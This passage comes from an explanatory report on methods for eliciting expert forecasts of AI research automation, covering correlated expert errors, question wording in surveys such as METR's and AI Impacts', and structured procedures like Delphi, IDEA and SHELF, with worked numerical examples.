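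Academics face reputational pressures of their own. A professor told Field that scepticism is part of academic culture, where failing to criticise can look like ignorance. A PhD student said that people who raise the subject risk being taken for a "crackpot". Organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of academics that their answers would appear under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If the anonymous half expected faster progress, fear for their reputations would partly explain the academics' scepticism. If both halves gave the same answers, academic culture might still have shaped what they believe.

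The four former company researchers had mixed views on the path ahead, which are hard to interpret. They may have become less confident because they no longer see the latest systems or because they have less money at stake. Or perhaps the doubters were more likely to leave.

Company researchers' views deserve more weight if they come from direct experience, and less if they come from commercial interest. Scoring short-term forecasts is probably the most useful test, because it would show whether company researchers know something that others don't, whatever their motives. But someone could be very good at predicting next year's models and no better than anyone else at predicting what happens after full automation.

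### When twenty opinions count as two

Inviting more people is the obvious remedy for a small sample, but it helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *c*. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average estimate is then

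σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*

With *m* independent experts, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

For 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more experts can never raise it above 1/*c*, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors | 20 people | 200 people | 1,224 people |
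|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 1,224 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the number of frontier company employees who, according to Field, signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include several chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive. The number of signatures shows that the concern is widespread inside these companies. But the signatures may be no stronger evidence of how close automation is than a handful of independent opinions, because the signatories see similar systems and talk to one another.

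Experts can also share an error without meeting if they rely on the same evidence. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed cited work by METR, a nonprofit that estimates AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the trend in time horizons turns out to be a poor guide to real research, everyone who relied on it will be wrong in the same direction.

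For forecasts of full automation, *c* can't be measured until the outcomes are known. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, since experts may agree because they are all correct. But an organiser can still use the formula to decide whom to invite next. Two people with unrelated errors are worth slightly more than twenty whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, so an organiser with twenty company researchers should look for someone who relies on different evidence.

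Job titles are not a reliable way to find people with different views. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts differed little between professions, so most of the disagreement must be among members of the same profession. A workshop with five computer scientists, five economists and five policy specialists could look balanced even if all fifteen held similar views.

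The formula applies to estimates, not arguments. Many of the interviewees who contrasted having ideas with carrying them out thought AI lacked creativity, but two thought the harder problem was telling good ideas from bad ones. This argument would be worth hearing even if only one person had made it, and a smaller study could easily have missed it.

### Who counts as an expert

Forecasting an intelligence explosion takes three kinds of knowledge. AI researchers know which parts of their work an AI system can do. Economists study what happens when one input, such as labour, becomes abundant while another, such as computing power, stays scarce. Skilled forecasters know how to turn incomplete evidence into probabilities. Few people are good at all three, and the interview studies recruited mainly AI researchers. Field and colleagues' participant table lists one forecasting researcher and nobody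 described as an economist.

AI researchers are not necessarily experts on how much automation would speed up AI research. In Forethought's interviews, researchers could draw on experience to estimate how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone. But they also estimated the pace of the whole field with 900 times as much labour, which is closer to an economics question and concerns conditions that nobody has experienced.

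The LEAP panel is broader, with 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its organizers sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. That is a sensible way to learn what influential people think, but prominence may not make their forecasts more accurate.

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 life scientists and health specialists at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand to rate how well they and the other participants would do on factual questions in their field. Participants gave their ratings privately after brief introductions. They largely agreed about who the best experts were, and people's ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with the average rating from their peers. More experienced people generally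 got higher ratings.

But the ratings were a poor guide to who got the answers right. In the final round, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The average of the group's final answers usually did about as well as its most highly regarded member, or better.

Reputation may still be related to accuracy. Five of the six final correlations were in the expected direction, and with only 13 to 25 people in each workshop, a modest relationship could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The six correlations average about 0.2, which would mean that status accounted for roughly 5% of the differences in accuracy. An organiser choosing between two otherwise similar candidates could reasonably prefer the one with the better reputation, but should not let that person's opinion override everyone else's.

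Reputation may be an even weaker guide to who can forecast the automation of AI research well. Burgman and colleagues note that experience improves judgement in fields such as weather forecasting, where people soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with full automation. Burgman and colleagues recommend testing experts on questions with known answers, which would at least give less famous people a chance to show good judgement.

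Broader tests of skill would still leave out people whom the organisers never approach. The five companies in Field and colleagues' definition are all American or American-owned. Their evidence about China comes largely from one professor, who reported that people there consider an intelligence explosion far off and that Chinese companies care more about applications. He may be right, but one person's second-hand account can't replace interviews with researchers at Chinese companies.

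## Turning "acceleration" into questions that can be answered

Organisers need to ask experts questions with a threshold and a deadline. "Will AI progress accelerate?" has neither, so people who answer "yes" may be predicting anything from slightly better coding tools to an intelligence explosion, and nobody can score their answers afterwards. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid these problems in a pilot survey that METR published in August 2025. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in forecasting AI, whom METR calls experts.

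### Six years of progress in two

The main question was about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new AI model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Ajeya Cotra used the measure in a 2020 forecast of human-level AI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and some later models of automated research also use it.

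METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

Suppose that it grew by a factor of *g* in each of those six years, or *g*⁶ in total. To match this in two years, it must grow by a yearly factor *h* such that

*h*² ≥ *g*⁶, or *h* ≥ *g*³

If *g* was 10 (a round number for illustration), effective compute grew a millionfold in six years. Matching that in two years would require 1,000-fold growth a year. At 30-fold growth a year, it would take about four years, so progress would be only one and a half times as fast as before.

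Algorithms would probably have to supply most of the acceleration, because both groups of forecasters thought physical computing power was unlikely to start growing much faster. In an invented example, computing power accounts for a factor of 4 each year and algorithms for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to 10. Progress at three times that pace would be a factor of 1,000 a year (10³). If computing power kept growing fourfold, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 250, which is about six times their old pace, since 2.5⁶ is about 250. A forecaster who took "threefold" to mean that algorithms improve three times as fast would, in this example, be imagining far too small a change.

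The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline period. METR's introduction describes the same acceleration as fitting three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, into every year. The two descriptions agree only if effective compute grew as fast in those three years as it did between 2018 and 2024. If it had recently been growing 30-fold a year, 1,000-fold growth a year would be only about twice the recent pace.

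An intelligence explosion that began in mid-2028 would probably come too late to count. The last two-year period that qualifies begins at the start of 2027, and if effective compute grew only tenfold that year, it would have to grow 100,000-fold in 2028. A forecaster could therefore give this question a very low probability and still expect an intelligence explosion in the 2030s.

### Deciding when two models are equally good

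METR defines the growth in effective compute between two models through a thought experiment. Developers have the older model's algorithms and about three months to adapt them to a larger scale. The growth is the factor by which they would have to multiply their computing power to match the newer model. The experiment is impractical to run, since it could mean giving a 2018 design a million times as much computing power.

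The meaning of "match" is also unclear. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but this measure misses improvements developers make after the main training, such as those that produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. No single benchmark can replace this measure, because a test that an early model can partly pass is usually too easy to reveal differences between two later models. METR therefore asked participants to imagine a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

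The panel makes the question more relevant but harder to settle. To settle it, someone would have to convene a real panel, and its members would have to estimate growth in both periods. Small differences in their annual estimates would compound. If one member thought effective compute grew eightfold a year from 2018 to 2024 and another thought twelvefold, their six-year totals would differ by a factor of 11. Participants had to forecast the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

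Readers easily mistake a forecast of what experts will say for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best described the state of AI. The average expert's answer was 23%. According to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the description after criticism. An expert could be quite sure that about a quarter of the panel would say "rapid" and still think those panellists would be wrong.

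### The pilot's answers

The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after the main training were the most likely to speed up sharply.

METR also asked for forecasts conditional on AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which narrows the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration. But the median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so one person changing their answer can shift it, and the extra half a point isn't meaningful.

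The experts' median moved surprisingly little, from 20% overall to 20.5% if AI passes the month-long test. One person who gave both answers would have to be nearly certain that AI will pass or think that passing has very little to do with acceleration. A group's medians don't have to follow this logic, since some members may have raised their forecasts while others lowered theirs. METR's summary gives only the medians and leaves the individual changes to the Forecasting Research Institute's full write-up.

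Even the medians can become unclear when another report summarizes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the experts' original 20% but states that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under the month-long condition. Only the superforecasters' median rose to 18%. A reader might reasonably conclude that the experts had also become more confident, or even that they had become less confident.

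Both groups agreed that they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected AI to master the benchmark by 2027. If someone gives acceleration an 8% chance and success on RE-Bench a 90% chance, news of success can't raise their forecast of acceleration above 8.9%, because 0.08 / 0.9 is about 0.089. News of failure could lower it by much more. One participant also thought RE-Bench captured too little of the novelty and open-ended planning that research requires.

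Organisers should therefore ask how likely each condition is, as well as what would follow from it. Without that probability, they can't check whether a person's answers are consistent or work out how valuable the condition is as a crux. They should also avoid reading a conditional forecast as a causal claim. If AI beat people at month-long projects by 2027, that would suggest the whole field was moving quickly, which could raise the probability of threefold acceleration even if automated researchers contributed little to it.

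The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen outside AI. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, using measures such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four outcomes, while the experts' were above 18%. When the groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, their forecasts rose by similar proportions, so the experts' remained far higher.

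Participants' written explanations suggest that they were partly answering different questions. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of work, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical and technical barriers and human intervention. A follow-up could ask for each forecast twice, once assuming that AI can do nearly every desk job and once assuming that it can't. Any remaining gap between the two groups would then reflect disagreement about the effects of AI rather than the meaning of "threefold".

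METR's pilot is more useful as a test of the questions than as an estimate of the chance of acceleration. METR describes the results as only suggestive and warns that some of the medians are fragile, because answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. It also says that its eight experts do not represent AI experts in general. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a relevant master's degree, and three more had done research in machine learning.

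### One event, two dates

Forecasters' answers can depend on how a question is worded, even when it is worded carefully. The best evidence comes from the surveys of published AI researchers that Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has run since 2016. In each survey, some researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

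The two dates are decades apart, although they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its two dates appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

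| Survey | 50% chance that AI can do all tasks | 50% chance that AI can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

After eight years of AI progress, the forecast date for automating all tasks was 19 years earlier. In every survey, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made the forecast at least 56 years later.

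Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that the occupations group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led people to give later dates. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job. That would mean ignoring the instruction to consider only feasibility, which survey respondents sometimes do. AI Impacts could test the first explanation by giving some respondents the occupations question without the preceding questions.

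A second change of wording had a large effect in 2023. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of each milestone within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The rest estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks within 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 17. A workshop can ask each participant both ways and let them resolve any contradiction, which a mass survey can't easily do.

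*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 answers, reports that most press coverage has used the earlier date. It pools the two groups and combines their answers by a different method, which gives a median of 2073. A single date hides the fact that people gave very different answers to nearly the same question.

The surveys' question about an intelligence explosion also asks respondents to judge an argument rather than make a forecast. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress *could* become more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023, the median respondent gave about an even chance that this was "broadly correct". As at the CSET workshop, agreement that something could happen is not a forecast that it will. The survey also asked for the chance of a dramatic increase in the rate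 of technological progress after high-level machine intelligence, and the median respondent gave 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These answers don't strictly conflict with the even chance, since five years lies between two and thirty, but a journalist could report either "even chance" or "20%" from the same survey.

Wording can also affect who answers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear that AI will end humanity, and that some asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Every conditional question asks people to assume something, which sceptics may take as pressure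 to concede the point. Asking for the probability of the condition first, and accepting zero as an answer, would probably persuade more of them to take part.

### What exactness costs

Some questions leave almost nothing to interpret. *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-bench?* (2025), on the forecasting site Metaculus, specifies a score and a time budget of between 8 and 32 hours. It opened in June 2025, and its 13 participants gave a median forecast of March 2027. People can be good at such questions. The median forecast of RE-Bench progress in 2025 was basically right, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. But METR's forecasters had already said that a high score on this benchmark would hardly change their view of acceleration.

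Time horizons come somewhat closer to what people care about, because they show how long the tasks AI can complete are. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecasters predicted the longest horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. When the survey opened in April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The question has a starting value, a date and a named source for the answer. However, METR's tasks are software tasks, and an AI system could complete very long ones without being able to choose a promising research direction.

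The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also uses company valuations as a measure. One question asks when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will first report valuations of $10 billion or more. The median expert gives this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Such companies would be striking evidence that AI can replace staff, but investors might be overvaluing them, or they might rely on contractors. A large AI company could also automate all of its research without laying anyone off, leaving the count at zero.

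Exact questions are also harder to write than they look. Even professionals at forecasting platforms often have to annul a question or settle a dispute about what it meant.

METR's effective-compute question has the opposite weakness. It is close to what people want to know, but it would have to be settled by a panel that doesn't exist. Organisers can combine both kinds of question. Participants could forecast next year's longest time horizon, then give two probabilities of a threefold acceleration, one if the horizon passes a certain length and one if it doesn't. The first forecast can be scored within a year. The other two remain matters of opinion for longer, but they show how participants would interpret the measurement before the result is known.

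### Repairing a bad question

The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 about "recursive self-improvement". It described this as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, 26.2% of the researchers said that this already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. The poll is small, but the wide spread suggests that the researchers understood the question differently. For example, AI that writes most of a company's code already fits the "helping to create" part of the description.

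| Check | The poll's question | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Would two people with the same facts give the same answer? | No. "Helping" and "little" could mean almost anything. | Specify the work: 20 research questions from unpublished machine learning papers, with no human help. |
| Is there a threshold? | No. | At least 10 of the AI's papers must earn a "weak accept" or better. |
| Is there one deadline? | No. Respondents choose from ranges of years. | 1 January 2029. |
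| Who settles it? | Nobody. | Three reviewers per paper, who took no part in the forecasting and don't know whether a person or an AI wrote it. |
| What happens if the evidence is missing? | The question doesn't cover this. | If nobody runs the test, the question is void. It does not count as a "no". |
| Does it ask about one thing at a time? | No. It combines the ability to do research with continuing improvement. | Ask about improvement separately, as a conditional forecast. |
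| Would the answer change anyone's mind? | Hardly, since people can't agree on what it means. | Ask how likely acceleration is if AI passes the test, and if it fails. |

The repaired version has three parts:

1. Before 1 January 2029, will AI agents working without human help write papers on at least 10 of 20 unpublished research questions that most of their reviewers rate "weak accept" or better?
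2. If they do, how likely is it that a panel of nine people, whom the organisers name today, will decide by majority in January 2032 that AI advanced as much in some two-year period before then as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024?
3. How likely is the same verdict if they don't?

The revised question is longer and doesn't capture everything the original was about, since an agent could write acceptable papers without being able to improve a leading AI model. The second and third parts still depend on a panel's judgement, although forecasters would know who was on it. A "no" to the first part would apply only to models the organisers could access, which may be months behind the ones companies use internally.

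## Discussion and revision of estimates

An expert can give a poor first estimate even when the question is clear, by misreading a definition, overlooking a fact or typing the wrong number. Other people can catch these mistakes, but they can also talk the expert out of a correct answer. Organisers therefore follow set procedures between the first estimate and the final one, which differ mainly in how freely experts talk to one another and in who produces the final figure.

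### Four procedures

In the Delphi method, each expert answers a questionnaire alone, a coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. The rounds end when the answers have mostly stopped changing, or after a number fixed in advance. Organisers usually report the median of the last round. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes an early trial in which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Over five questionnaires, the highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Because no such attack took place, nobody could check whether the final answers were any better than the first ones.

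IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), it combines the most valuable steps of earlier procedures. Experts study the question and privately give an estimate with a range. They then see how their answers compare with everyone else's, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences. The experts don't have to agree. Each privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

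The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, does ask experts to agree on an estimate. Anthony O'Hagan, one of its developers, describes the procedure in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). Experts read the same file of evidence, and each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles (the values that the true answer has a one-in-four chance of falling below or above). The facilitator draws each person's answers as a curve, and the experts discuss why the curves differ. The group then settles on a single curve for what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, so an expert can accept it and still hold a different opinion. The facilitator points out what the curve implies, such as a 5% chance of a very high value, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong. ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares SHELF, IDEA,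 a modified Delphi and other procedures in its guidance for healthcare decisions.

The most demanding procedure comes from earthquake science. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a process for estimating earthquake hazard at sites such as nuclear power plants, where geologists' disagreements can change the design of a building. Its more elaborate versions take years and include at least three workshops. At the first, participants identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, proponents defend rival models and answer challenges. Evaluators then build a preliminary model of the hazard. At the last workshop, the model is tested and the evaluators learn which of their judgements affect the result most. Independent reviewers follow the whole process.

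Under SSHAC's rules, a proponent may argue for one theory, but an evaluator must weigh all of them and take responsibility for the final model, which has to cover the full range of technically defensible views. CSET's workshop was much less structured. If it had used these rules, Larsen and Kapoor could have argued as proponents, and the evaluators would have had to justify in writing how much weight they gave each side.

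### One question through IDEA

Suppose organisers ask four experts how many of 100 software tasks an AI agent will complete without human help. The tasks will be chosen at random from an AI company's research division in June 2027. During the "investigate" step, each expert reads the background material alone. Each then gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and a best estimate, and says how confident they are that the true answer lies within their range.

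The ranges aren't comparable yet, because one expert may be 60% confident and another 90%. The facilitator converts them all to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80 and dividing by the stated confidence. Aisha's best estimate is 45 and her range is 30 to 60, so each end is 15 away. She is 60% confident, and 15 × 80 / 60 is 20, so her adjusted range is 25 to 65.

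| First round | Low | High | Best estimate | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 30 | 60 | 45 | 60% | 25–65 |
| Bruno | 18 | 50 | 30 | 80% | 18–50 |
| Carla | 57 | 84 | 75 | 90% | 59–83 |
| Dev | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50% | 34–66 |
| Average | | | 50 | | 34–66 |

The conversion is only a convenience, since confidence doesn't grow in proportion to the width of a range. The experts can correct an adjusted range that doesn't match their beliefs. Asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler, but *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* cites research in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own level of confidence.

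The experts now see the table with code names instead of their real names. They learn in discussion that Carla counted a task as complete if the code passed automatic tests, while the others assumed that an engineer also had to accept it. The facilitator rules that an engineer must accept it. Dev mentions that agents completed 38 of 100 similar tasks in a trial last year, which Bruno did not know. Everyone then answers again in private.

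| Second round | Low | High | Best estimate | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 30 | 60 | 45 | 60% | 25–65 |
| Bruno | 25 | 55 | 40 | 75% | 24–56 |
| Carla | 40 | 70 | 55 | 75% | 39–71 |
| Dev | 37 | 67 | 52 | 75% | 36–68 |
| Average | | | 48 | | 31–65 |

The organisers report 48, with a range of 31 to 65. A simple average is the usual way to combine answers in IDEA, though there are others. The best estimates differed by as much as 45 before the discussion and now differ by at most 15, so the discussion appears to have worked.

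Now suppose that the agent completes 62 tasks. Aisha is as far off as before and the other three are closer, but the error of the group's average has grown from 12 to 14. This is because Carla's first estimate, which was much too high, had partly cancelled out the others' low ones. If the agent had completed 40 tasks instead, the error of the average would have fallen from 10 to 8. The experts would have converged just as much in either case, so their convergence is not evidence that the average became more accurate.

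### What can go wrong in a discussion

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen or given. If Carla had opened the meeting by announcing 75, the others might have started from that figure and adjusted too little. All four procedures can prevent this by collecting estimates or preliminary models before the experts hear the group's numbers. But people also anchor on their own first answers, and writing those answers down may make this worse. Asking for the low and high values first is a partial remedy, because experts have to imagine both a bad and a good outcome before they settle on a best estimate.

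Experts may also defer to status. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that group discussion reduces ambiguity but risks dominating personalities and halo effects, in which people who are impressive in one respect seem right about everything else. An IDEA exercise on emerging biotechnology, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and didn't seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort the scores. In a field as small as AI forecasting, participants may recognise each other's arguments despite code names. The private second estimate is therefore a more important protection than code names, because a junior researcher can let a chief scientist win the argument and still write down a different number. SHELF gives less protection because the group agrees on its final curve in the open.

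Shared-information bias is harder to notice. Groups spend most of their time on facts that everyone already knows, because any member can bring these up and the others can confirm them. In the example, Dev's trial result was the most useful fact anyone had, but the four could easily have spent an hour on a famous benchmark instead. Participants are more likely to share what only they know if they give written reasons with their first estimates, or if a facilitator asks each of them what the others might not know. SSHAC workshops also include specialists who attend only to present data.

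Group polarisation means that discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. If most participants expect rapid automation, they will mostly hear arguments for it and may leave expecting it sooner than they did when they arrived. Private voting doesn't solve this, because participants may be sincerely persuaded. The SSHAC requirement to represent every defensible view is a better safeguard. Organisers can also invite people who disagree, or divide participants into groups that hold separate discussions.

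### Evidence on whether discussion helps

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed controlled experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than a simple combination of people's independent answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. These counts don't measure how much better Delphi did. Many of the experiments tested students on factual questions and gave them little feedback beyond the group's average, whereas in a real Delphi exercise, specialists see each other's reasons.

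In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone, to see other people's forecasts without discussing them, or to work in teams that argued online. The teams were more accurate than the people who worked alone. *Superforecasting*, by Dan Gardner and Mellers's co-author Philip Tetlock, puts the difference in the first year at 23%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams had better forecasters to begin with. But team members could share research and encourage each other for months, which a two-day workshop can't reproduce.

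*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. First, 5,180 people answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, each person answered all eight again alone. The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete answer sheets.

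The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers from the people in those groups. Individuals' own errors fell by 31% after the discussion. The average answers to the four questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%, so answering a second time didn't help much by itself. Participants in a smaller laboratory version said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. Simple rules, such as following the most confident member, could not explain the groups' accuracy.

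People's answers moved closer together within each group while the groups' averages moved further apart, which Navajas and colleagues compare to group polarisation. Different groups were converging on different answers, so agreement within one group did not show that its answer was right. Combining answers across groups helped because the groups' errors partly cancelled out. Revised answers that each came from a different group gave 26% less error on average than the same number taken from complete groups. An organiser with 20 experts should therefore consider holding four separate discussions of five people instead of one discussion of 20.

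This may not carry over well to AI forecasting. Someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower is roughly as tall as an 80-storey building can convince four strangers in a minute, because they can recognise a good argument. No one can settle a dispute about research after full automation that way. The experts may also have already heard each other's arguments many times.

The IDEA exercise on the Great Barrier Reef, from the study that found recruitment route made no clear difference, is closer to a real workshop. Participants forecast measurements such as starfish density, then discussed their forecasts by email in small groups for ten days. Of the 44 people who then changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true answer about 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

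As in the invented example, the group averages improved less than the individual estimates. When individuals changed a best estimate, the new one was closer to the truth 67% of the time, compared with 52% for group averages, which is barely better than chance. Some of the largest individual gains came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant forecast 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then told the group this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. There was no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from participants simply thinking again, although the results on the undiscussed questions in Buenos Aires suggest that this effect is small.

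Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that IDEA also performed well on geopolitical questions compared with a simple average and a prediction market. IDEA's developers ran both tests, so independent ones would be valuable.

### IDEA on a question about AI policy

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a three-hour online workshop that used IDEA. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build, by the end of 2035, an AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. They then estimated the probability that the US government would lead the project, so the workshop produced no estimate of whether or when such a system will arrive.

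The government would count as leading the project only if it both decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and AI companies.

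The workshop began with training in forecasting, mainly for the policy experts. Participants entered their forecasts and reasons privately in an app, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. Next, the organisers showed them how often the US government had led comparable projects in the past. They had classified 35 American innovations, some of which belong to more than one group:

| Past innovations | Led by the government | Possible similarity to the AI system |
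|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Affects many industries, so companies can profit from it |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | Hard to build, with an uncertain payoff |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | Attracts both companies and governments |
| Projects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | May be extremely expensive |
| Important AI models | 23% | Belongs to the same field |

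An interactive tool let participants weight each group by how relevant they thought it was. With equal weights it gave 59%, with a 90% range of 21 to 88%. These base rates could inform the forecasts but not settle them, because someone who compares the system to a megaproject starts from 78% and someone who compares it to earlier AI models starts from 23%. One participant pointed out that the government had led fewer such projects since the Cold War.

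After a discussion led by a facilitator from RAND, participants made their final forecasts. The average was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. The most likely form of government project was a consortium of laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor, at 9%. If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in control. Those who doubted the government would lead mostly thought it would prefer to support private companies, or that the system might arrive before it could act. Those who thought it might lead often mentioned competition with China.

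Participants also gave a 90% range around each probability, an odd request for an event that will happen at most once. Anderson-Samways and Delaney explained it as the range that would probably contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, the range ran from 11% to 61%.

Eight of the 11 participants wrote that the base rates had led them to raise their main forecast. But the changes were fairly small on average, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that neither the base rates nor the discussion had much influence. They point out that initial forecasts strongly predicted final ones, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This means that participants mostly kept their positions relative to one another, but R² doesn't measure how far the whole group moved. If every participant had raised their forecast by 20 percentage points, R² would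 have been exactly 1.

The average width of the ranges also hardly changed, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. But the two participants with the lowest final forecasts became much less certain. One went from a range of 2–16% to 0–35%, and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%. Widening an overconfident expert's range may be the most useful thing a discussion can do for them, and the group's average doesn't show it. The workshop also exposed a misreading, as the starfish exercise had. Several participants had missed that they were supposed to assume a government-led project when answering the question about military control, so their first answers were invalid.

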